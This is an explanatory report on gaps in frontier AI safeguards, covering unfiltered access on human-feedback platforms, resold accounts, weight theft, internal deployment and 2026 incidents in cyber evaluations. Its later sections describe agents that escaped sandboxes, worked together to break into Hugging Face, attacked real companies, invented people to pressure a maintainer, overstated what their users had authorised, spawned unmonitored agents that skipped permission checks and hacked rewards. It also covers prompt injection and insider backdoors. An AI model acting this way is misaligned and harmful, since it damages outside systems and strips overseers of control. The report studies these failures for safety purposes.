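Contractors on human-feedback platforms are paid to talk to a model and rate its answers, and developers use the ratings in post-training. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web, thezvi and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, all take these figures from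 Anthropic's report.

A software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use caused the gap. The platforms' traffic also carried the flag, so the system in effect treated 50,000 outside workers as company staff. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and stopped the system from recording what they would have detected, so no warning reached a reviewer. The models' trained refusals were the only safeguard that still applied.

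Anthropic had always planned some exemptions, and wrote in its May 2025 safeguards plan that some users could have models whose output the classifiers did not restrict. In an October 2024 outline, it had said that it would assess each partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the proposed work, and that this vetting would compensate for the missing safeguard. The feedback platforms also lacked the safeguard, but outside vendors did the vetting there. Anthropic found that many of them could not have screened out even the attackers in the less demanding of its two weapons threat models, which concerns known weapons rather than new ones. It concluded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to draw harmful answers out of a model.

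To find out whether anyone had done so, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent in those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

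This evidence is much better than none, but it is weakest for red-teaming, where by Anthropic's own reasoning the search should be most thorough. The company's example of how an attacker could have gained access was a red-teaming job, which would also have given the attacker a good excuse for asking dangerous questions. Staff read about 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 came from an attacker, a random sample of that size had roughly a one-in-twelve chance of including it. Even then, the reader might not have recognised it, because a real attempt could look the same as an assigned one.

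Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, because most of the conversations were short and it believes serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But the totals work out at about 2,660 exchanges per person, and someone could spread a long project over many short conversations, none of them alarming alone. Thezvi also disputes the need for repeated interaction, since an attacker who is already competent may be stuck on one specific problem that a single good answer could solve.

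Neither objection shows that anyone misused the access, but they mean that the case for low harm depends mostly on how few people want to build such weapons, which Anthropic's safeguards do not affect.

The company wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also corrected its February Risk Report, which had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low while the gap was still open. It now says the rating should have been low. In February, the company had not considered the feedback platforms as a place where risk could arise. Better tests of the model or the filters wouldn't have fixed that, because they wouldn't have shown that 50,000 people were using the model where the filters did not run. Thezvi suggests that when someone claims to have got around the classifiers, there is a good chance they avoided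 them entirely and never had to defeat them.

### Resold access

An approved user can also resell access. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

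Identity checks and login security don't prevent resale because they depend on the account holder wanting to keep other people out. An identity check examines the seller, whose passport can be genuine, and not the buyer. A hardware security key proves that the seller is present at login, but a willing seller will cooperate. Anthropic requires organisations in its cyber programme to replace their API keys every week, which shuts out a thief with an old key, but a seller can give the buyer the new one.

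Shared accounts also make monitoring harder. If 200 buyers share one account, one buyer's gradual steps towards an attack are scattered among other buyers' essays, code and translations in the developer's records. A careful buyer can also split the work across accounts from several sellers. When the developer bans an account, the seller loses some stock and the buyers go to another seller.

Some legitimate products have the same structure, since many companies send their own customers' requests to a model through a single account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes two ways researchers hid who they were. In one case, access came from an unsupported region through rented computers in the United States, with an automatically generated account. In the other, requests came through a platform that served many life scientists,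 including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. An identity check would have identified only the platform, not the scientists using it. Anthropic flagged the activity because of how the users behaved, including their efforts to obscure the purpose of their work.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or API key against that customer's own systems and staff. It caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time, which it gives as another reason for retaining data for 30 days. Customers exempt from this retention lose that chance of detection.

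A buyer of ordinary access still faces the filters and the model's refusals, but gains anonymity and freedom from bans. This matters because public models are already useful to criminals. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos. A resold trusted-access account would be worse because the model would also refuse the buyer less.

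### Stolen weights

The wrappers around a hosted model run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere avoids all of them. The only safeguard copied with the weights is the model's training to refuse, and a little retraining can undo it. The stolen model is then like a modified open-weight model, except that the developer never chose to release it.

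Anyone who steals the weights of the public model, Fable 5, also gets the restricted one, Mythos 5, because the two share the same weights. Every server that runs Fable 5 for the public therefore holds the restricted model too.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 standard, or ASL-3, a set of rules for models that might help someone build weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation, which prevents any employee from accessing the model's weights without a colleague's approval. If one employee in a thousand were dishonest, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be dishonest about once in a million. The real protection is weaker than that, because a dishonest employee can choose whom to ask, and an honest colleague may approve a request without reading it.

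Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. This works because weights are very large files, while a model's answers are short. For example, a hypothetical terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second, but more than 11 days at a megabyte per second. Theft is still possible, but the limit gives the company days to notice an unusual stream of data.

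According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed these controls to protect against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard's scope excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of unknown flaws, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. This exclusion has grown, as shown by the version history of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the standard (Anthropic, 2026). Before 14 May 2025, the only insiders explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Since then, the standard has excluded all sophisticated insiders, including some of the people best placed to steal the weights.

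Cloud companies' staff run many of the computers that store the weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the security standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered threats from employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the exception for state-backed attackers could not reasonably include them. This argument concerns what Anthropic had promised and is not evidence that anyone at those companies tried to take anything.

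Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work and have to rely on Anthropic's description and assurances. The August report lists ten controls, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without showing which six. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief. Thezvi considers ASL-3 inadequate for Anthropic's strongest models, one of which the company uses only internally.

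Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at several providers, some with less mature security than others, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Its other safeguards also increase the incentive to steal the weights, because stricter customer checks, longer data retention and defences against distillation make it harder to get unfiltered answers through an account.

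### Counting the people with access

A threat model for a hosted AI system usually starts with a type of attacker, such as a stranger with a jailbreak or a spy with a stolen password. In the cases above, it should also include the number of people with access, because the chance of misuse grows with that number, as it does with approved organisations. If one person in 100,000 would seriously misuse a model without its filters, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in 2,000 for 50 people, 3% for 3,000 (a plausible reading of Lindner's "thousands") and 39% for 50,000. The rate is invented. Vetting should lower it, but a vendor with poor screening lowers it very little, and a job that offers unfiltered access may attract applicants who want to misuse it.

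Each safeguard has its own set of people who can get past it, so one total for the whole company wouldn't be enough. Most of the 50,000 feedback workers, for example, could hold open-ended conversations without the biology filter but had no way to copy the weights through that access. A useful count would record, for each model and each safeguard, how many people can work without it, which organisation employs them, who vetted them and how long they have had access. It would include staff at vendors and cloud companies, as well as outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* asks outside testers to commit to a set of best practices if they test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

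A developer can compile most of this from its own systems and contracts, provided it checks which filters are actually running and doesn't rely on the settings it intended. Resold access is the exception, because the seller has good reason to hide how many customers share the account. The developer can only estimate that number from the account's activity.

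## Models used inside the company that built them

A developer's own staff can get past the public safeguards without a stolen key or a verified account, and many of them use a model before it has a public interface. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The engineer in the museum example, who sent the request to an unfiltered internal server, was using such a system.

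A strict reading of "exclusively" would leave out Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5, which staff rely on for coding and for producing training data, because the model also has outside users. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) therefore count any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) include a released model if the internal version is more capable, has wider access or has fewer filters.

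These definitions are more similar than they look, because Stix and colleagues write about whole systems, not just weights. An unfiltered version of Mythos 5 that only staff can use therefore counts as an internal deployment, even though customers use the same weights. The Apollo definition still doesn't cover staff who use the same version as customers to write training code. These staff don't bypass any filter, but the model can reach things inside the company that it can't reach from a customer's account.

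Stix and colleagues describe three ways an internal deployment can differ from a public one: the system itself, with its safeguards and permissions; who may use it, which they call privileged access; and the valuable work those people use it for, which they call privileged application. They called much of this speculative in 2025, when developers had published little about their internal use. Developers have since disclosed enough to check parts of their account.

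### Permission to read, write and execute

A model's affordances are the tools, permissions and resources through which it can affect the world. Stix and colleagues sort them into permissions to read, write and execute. Suppose a training run slows down overnight and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. With read permission, the agent can open the logs and the training code. With write permission, it can save a proposed fix to the script that feeds data to the run. With execute permission, it can restart the run using the edited script.

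The possible damage grows with each permission. An agent that can only read may leak a trade secret or learn how the company monitors its models. If it can also write repairs, an engineer can still catch a mistake before anyone runs the code. If it can run the code itself, the mistake takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues described human review of AI-written code as the best current practice, but expected models to produce code faster than people could check it. They also noted that an internal model might get permissions that no customer account would have, such as control over its own or its successor's weights, training or oversight. Execute permission can extend to the physical world, through robots or people who follow a model's directions.

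Developers have a strong reason to be generous with permissions. An agent that must stop and ask before each experiment runs fewer experiments.

### Who uses the model, and for what

A company may give model access to all its staff, selected teams or only a few leaders. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who could notice someone else misusing it.

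Some users may also be able to change the system prompt. Stix and colleagues observe that an employee with that power could instruct a model to always act in the employee's interest. While they were writing, news outlets reported that the system prompt of Grok 3, a public model from the AI company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer appeared to confirm the reports. Far fewer people could spot such an instruction in a model used only inside the company.

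A company can use its own model to answer an employee's questions, do part of a project, or replace whole teams. AI research is the most valuable use because a better model can help build its own successor. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. They also report that Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Because staff were estimating their own productivity, this is better evidence of heavy use than of the exact gain.

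Mistakes in this kind of work also last longer and affect more than a wrong answer to one customer in a chat window, because a flaw in training code or training data can carry over into every model the company builds with it.

### Why protection may be weaker inside

Staff can start using a model before the developer has finished its safety work. Anthropic can vet employees in a way that it can't vet strangers, but its staff had an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, more than three months before the company considered its safeguards strong enough for a public release.

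Safeguards also hinder research. A scientist testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon learns little if the model refuses to discuss the subject. Developers therefore keep helpful-only models, which don't refuse. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic had helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview during training and used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. The comparison groups used the older Opus 4.6 or no AI. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to measure how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations, since refusals would have hidden part of its ability.

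A helpful-only model is fairly easy to control in a trial with a few participants. The risk grows if the same model is built into everyday internal tools, because anyone who uses those tools gets abilities that are blocked in the public version. Staff may also retrain base models for their own projects. Stix and colleagues warn that these versions are hard to track and that other employees may reuse them without checking what they contain.

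The third reason for weaker protection is reputation. A chatbot that harms a customer can end up in the news, while a failure inside the company may never become public, so Stix and colleagues expect developers to have less incentive to make internal systems safe. This is only partly convincing, because stolen weights or a ruined training run would hurt the company itself. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Such self-interest protects the company's property, but it does less to prevent harm to outsiders, such as an attack that an employee plans with a model's help.

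### Known, monitored and few

A developer can reply that its staff need fewer safeguards than the public because it knows who they are, monitors their work and employs few of them. This is a good argument for human users, since an employee has a contract, a manager and a career to lose. If one person in 100,000 were a serious misuser, to invent a rate, a company with 5,000 staff would have about a 5% chance of employing one, and hiring checks should lower that. But outsiders can't easily check the claim that few people have access. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models and how senior they are.

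The argument changes when the user is an AI agent, and Stix and colleagues think some internal models may eventually be used only by agents. A developer knows which model an agent runs on and can test the agent thousands of times before deploying it, which isn't possible with a new employee. But an agent has no career to lose, and the tests help only if it behaves the same way once deployed. There may also be many agents, since one employee can start hundreds and each of those may be able to start more.

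Monitoring can fail even though it should be the easiest part, since everything an agent does passes through the company's computers. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes one such failure, which ai.rud.is and thezvi both recount. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster, a large group of linked computers, that held very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring didn't cover this employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, the computations that people and programs had set running on the cluster. Anthropic found out about the agents because of the deletions.

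The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that deliberately deleted other people's jobs to free computing power for itself might have caused the same damage. The company knew who the employee was and had given them permission to use the cluster, but this neither prevented the deletions nor helps explain them.

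Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. In mid-August its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. By the end of the month it had expanded monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, and it was building controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

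Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after the model had overstated what its user had authorised. Very rarely, the model launched further agents with permission checks turned off, much as in the incident on the cluster. All of this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), or fewer than 100 in a million. That figure excludes anything that happened where no monitor was running.

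Monitors can miss things too. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. So "known, monitored and few" is a reasonable defence of giving access to an employed chemist whose work the company logs, but the defence of giving it to an agent depends much more on monitoring and on limits to what the agent may do.

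### Mythos Preview and Model 2

The gap between internal use and release varies widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, although OpenAI's staff may have used it earlier. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, the only outsiders with access were the organisations in Project Glasswing.

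Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether the model would act as its developer intends. The review included checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability. A day is enough to run many automated tests but too short to learn how a model behaves on week-long projects, so staff would have discovered that by using it.

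In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed another model, "Model 2", which may only ever be used internally. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company was using both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release.

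Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's overall capability index it led by 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 mainly for internal work and didn't work on some general skills, which would explain why its lead was small on the index and large on the research test. But the research test is an inconsistent measure, since the older Mythos Preview scored higher on it than Mythos 5.

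Anthropic considered Model 2's lead smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It was also less confident in its risk assessment than in previous reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A low risk rating then depends more on staff judgement, and only insiders had experience with Model 2.

Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so Model 2 may no longer be its strongest model. Model 2 can still affect people outside the company who have no access to it, for example if some of the data it generated was used to train a public model.

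### What developers' own rules cover

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed developers about their rules for broad internal deployment. OpenAI said that outside safety tests took place after its staff had broad access. Another company said it finished such tests before staff got broad access. One respondent had no formal risk-management requirements for internal use, while another said it put the same effort into managing internal and external risks.

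The institute also gave companies a list of specific safeguards to choose from. Two companies said they gave staff time-limited access to helpful-only models, and only for a legitimate research need. One said it logged all internal inputs and outputs and kept them for at least 30 days. None selected analysing every internal interaction for abnormal activity, though two respondents, including OpenAI, answered in their own words instead of choosing from the list. These answers are self-reported, and they describe requirements that a company can fail to apply to everyone, as the incident on Anthropic's cluster illustrates.

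OpenAI referred the institute to its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches or is likely to reach "Critical" capability, whether or not the company releases it. OpenAI had no such model at the time, so the rule had no effect. It began to apply with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

The other leading developers' frameworks also mention internal use. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's concern about AI systems that sabotage work inside a company, and Google DeepMind's measures for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. Developers have published more about how they would deal with a misbehaving model than a misbehaving employee,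 partly because describing their defences would help an employee get around them. Delaney and colleagues consider the lack of reporting on insiders a gap in current practice. They suggest that developers report on insiders confidentially to regulators, since some laws already require developers to report internal risks to them.

Anthropic has a more ambitious goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". Before its models can largely automate AI research, it plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Thezvi thinks the company isn't close to this and that it wouldn't be enough anyway, since complete logs wouldn't address the concentration of power in whoever controls the models.

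### Staff, intruders and the model itself

An internal model can cause harm if an employee misuses it, an intruder gains access to it, or it acts against its instructions. A control that works against one of these may do nothing about another. Strict hiring checks won't stop an intruder, for example, and a login requirement won't restrain an agent that is already logged in.

| Threat | What the company relies on | What a test of the public product leaves out |
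|---|---|---|
| A staff member misuses the model | Vetting, limits on access, logs | Unfiltered and helpful-only versions |
| An intruder reaches the model | Network and account security, the model's resistance to planted instructions | The internal network and the accounts on it |
| The model acts against instructions | Its training, narrow permissions, monitoring | The code, data and computers it can change inside the company |

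An employee can also change the model itself. Stix and colleagues describe a rogue employee who subtly alters the training data so that each new generation of models remains loyal to that person. Filters on the model's answers wouldn't detect this, because the employee wouldn't be asking it for anything harmful. The company would need somebody else to review changes to the training process.

Researchers disagree about how much attention to give intruders who target internal models. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, argue that unreleased models are a prime target for foreign states and that the industry's security is probably insufficient. Delaney and colleagues later excluded outside attackers who aren't working with an insider, because stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one. That may be true, but the internal model is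 more valuable to steal if it is stronger. An intruder who gets into the company's network could also run hidden jobs on the model without copying its weights.

An attacker might not need to enter the network. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read and obey. If the agent runs without the usual classifiers, the attacker indirectly gets a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone could get meaningful help with biological weapons in this way. One of its arguments, as ai.rud.is recounts, is that people would already be hijacking such agents to get free computing if it worked reliably, and no large operation of that kind has come to light. This is decent evidence against hijacking on a large scale, but weaker evidence against hijacking by a spy or weapon-builder, who may need to succeed only a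 few times and would take care not to be noticed.

The third threat is that the model itself could cause harm, without any malicious person involved. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far but acknowledged that it sometimes took concerning actions. The company examined several ways a model could cause serious harm, including copying its own weights out of the company and running persistently on the company's computers outside the company's control. Models have already exceeded the limits set for them during tests, most seriously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

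Sources disagree about whether honest mistakes belong under this heading. Delaney and colleagues leave out bugs and failures of ability, as does Anthropic's threat model for misalignment. If Anthropic's account of the deleted jobs is right, both exclude that incident. Thezvi objects that much of the harm in the OpenAI incidents was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, so a threat model limited to intentional harm will miss a lot. The objection is persuasive when deciding what an agent may do, because an agent without permission to delete other people's jobs can't delete them either by mistake or on purpose.

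Tests of the public product give little information about any of these threats. Testers typically send harmful requests through the public interface and count how many the safeguards block. Fable 5's failure on Anthropic's offensive cyber tasks, for example, depended on classifiers that an employee using the same weights might not face. The result also doesn't show how well the company protects its internal accounts, which an intruder would have to break into. A test in a chat window, where the model has no access to a training cluster, can't show what the model would do if it had permission to delete jobs on one.

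Some findings about the public version of a model also apply to the internal version when the two share weights. If the public version falsely claims to have finished a task, the internal one probably will too, and the consequences may be worse if the task was to check the safety of the next model. Model 2 has no public version to test, so even this limited inference isn't possible.

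## Tests run with the safeguards switched off

Developers switch safeguards off for some tests because safeguards hide part of what a model can do. If a filter stops the model on nine out of ten hacking tasks, a score of 10% reflects the filter more than the model's ability. But with the filter off, the ability it normally blocks can be used throughout the test, including by the model itself.

Cybersecurity tests are especially risky because the tester gives an agent tools, many hours and an instruction to break into something. As Anthropic points out, such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that these tests are safe only if properly contained. In 2026, models attacked real outside systems during tests run by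 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it runs this test without its production classifiers to estimate the most a model can do. The break-in involved two models, one of which was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused less often than the one customers get. The other, which caused most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release.

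Neither model had the production system prompt or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI's monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not this evaluation. The remaining safeguards were general security monitoring and the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection.

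OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the tasks and meant them to work in isolation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents contacted one another, got access to the internet, and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. Most agents already had the data they needed but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

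Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and someone's account on another service. Within OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that they could read 956 secrets stored there. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

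Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its network led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool led staff to suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided the run didn't need to stop. A week later, agents overloaded an internal service and made it unavailable. Security staff rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

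### What OpenAI's later comparisons can show

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI now believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The tests included a new evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the production ChatGPT system prompt and harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

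The technical report describes these experiments as preliminary. It compares the harness and prompt of the coding agent Codex with the lighter, generic prompts that the company uses for research models. Both accounts give the drop only as a ratio, so the number of attempts that would remain is unknown. A 100-fold drop would leave 100 attempts if half of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack the infrastructure, and two if 1% would. Either number would matter less if agents need each other's help, and METR found that they reached some milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone.

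OpenAI also reports that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This result is useful, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for these behaviours. An alert also helps only if people act on it. The 27 June alert reached people two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue.

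The production filters would have flagged the agents' work too and prevented the break-in, but probably in part by stopping the test itself. When Anthropic ran its own cyber classifiers on records of its incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Testers can keep monitoring and isolation in place without hiding what the model can do, so the July gaps in both were not necessary for testing.

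In September OpenAI also reported a comparison between two models. It put decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and let its production safeguards observe but not intervene. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the off-limits targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The lack of working safeguards can't explain the difference, because it applied to both models.

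Zero attempts in a simulation is still weaker evidence than it sounds. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, seeing none would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and at 3%, 600 of 20,000 agents would make an attempt. OpenAI had also built the test from an incident whose lessons it was applying to Astra's safeguards. A model might behave better when it recognises the decoys. The published comparison covers Sol and Astra but not the internal model that did most of the damage.

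Replaying an old incident can show that a safeguard would have reacted to what the agents did, but not what they would have done next. In Anthropic's replays, when an action was blocked, Claude Mythos 5 often tried a similar one. Those attempts were simple and the safeguard kept catching them, but the agents at OpenAI had already broken through defences that the company had tested.

Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's comparisons as thoroughly as its account of the agents' behaviour. METR's team spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its review did not cover confirming OpenAI's own report or assessing the company's planned fixes. The comparisons are reasonable evidence that the missing layers mattered, but much weaker evidence that they would stop the next incident.

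### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, which it disclosed in September. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents occurred in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic had left its cyber classifiers off. In the first three incidents Anthropic reported, the models still had their safety training.

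Four different models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and attacked anyway, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
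- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real. In most of Anthropic's replays from earlier points, it kept going.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried seven more times over the course of the run, and also broke into a stranger's machine.

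The Opus 4.6 run took place in January, so that break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Open internet access at the UK institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers turned off and gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a human attacker could use. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

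In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports ambiguity about how Anthropic and Irregular, an outside tester, each expected the internet-enabled tests to run. An outside tester needs the developer to turn off the classifiers, and the developer needs the tester to contain the model. A misunderstanding between them can leave a gap in the safeguards that neither knows about, as happened in this case.

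| Tester | Internet access | Earliest attack described here | When the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the block | 11 July, on Hugging Face's servers | 19–20 July |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | January | July and August |
| AISI | Open on purpose | 25 July | 28 July |

AISI was the quickest to notice, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it ended every run within an hour. But it had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

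### Missing safeguards or misaligned behaviour

These incidents may have happened because the testers removed the safeguards and failed to contain the models, or because the models themselves were misaligned. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats dangerous ability and misalignment as separate problems. An obedient model can help a criminal, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much harm. The Hugging Face incident involved both dangerous ability and misalignment.

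In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure by the testers than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrongly told that nothing they reached was real. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Anthropic's best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed a point just before the model committed to its attack, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it took out-of-bounds actions about as often as before. Anthropic calls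 this biased reasoning and recklessness. Telling the model unambiguously that the system was real did stop the original attack, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

This revised account deserves some extra weight because it is less comfortable for Anthropic. An open connection is easy to close, but the company could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

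Comparing models also supports the misalignment explanation. In AISI's tests, all run with the classifiers off, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These numbers are small, some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and a weaker model might have behaved well only because it couldn't do otherwise. Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack avoids the last problem by making the attack easy. None of Anthropic's production models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in flawed environments did so in 38% of runs. Those environments encouraged reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended.

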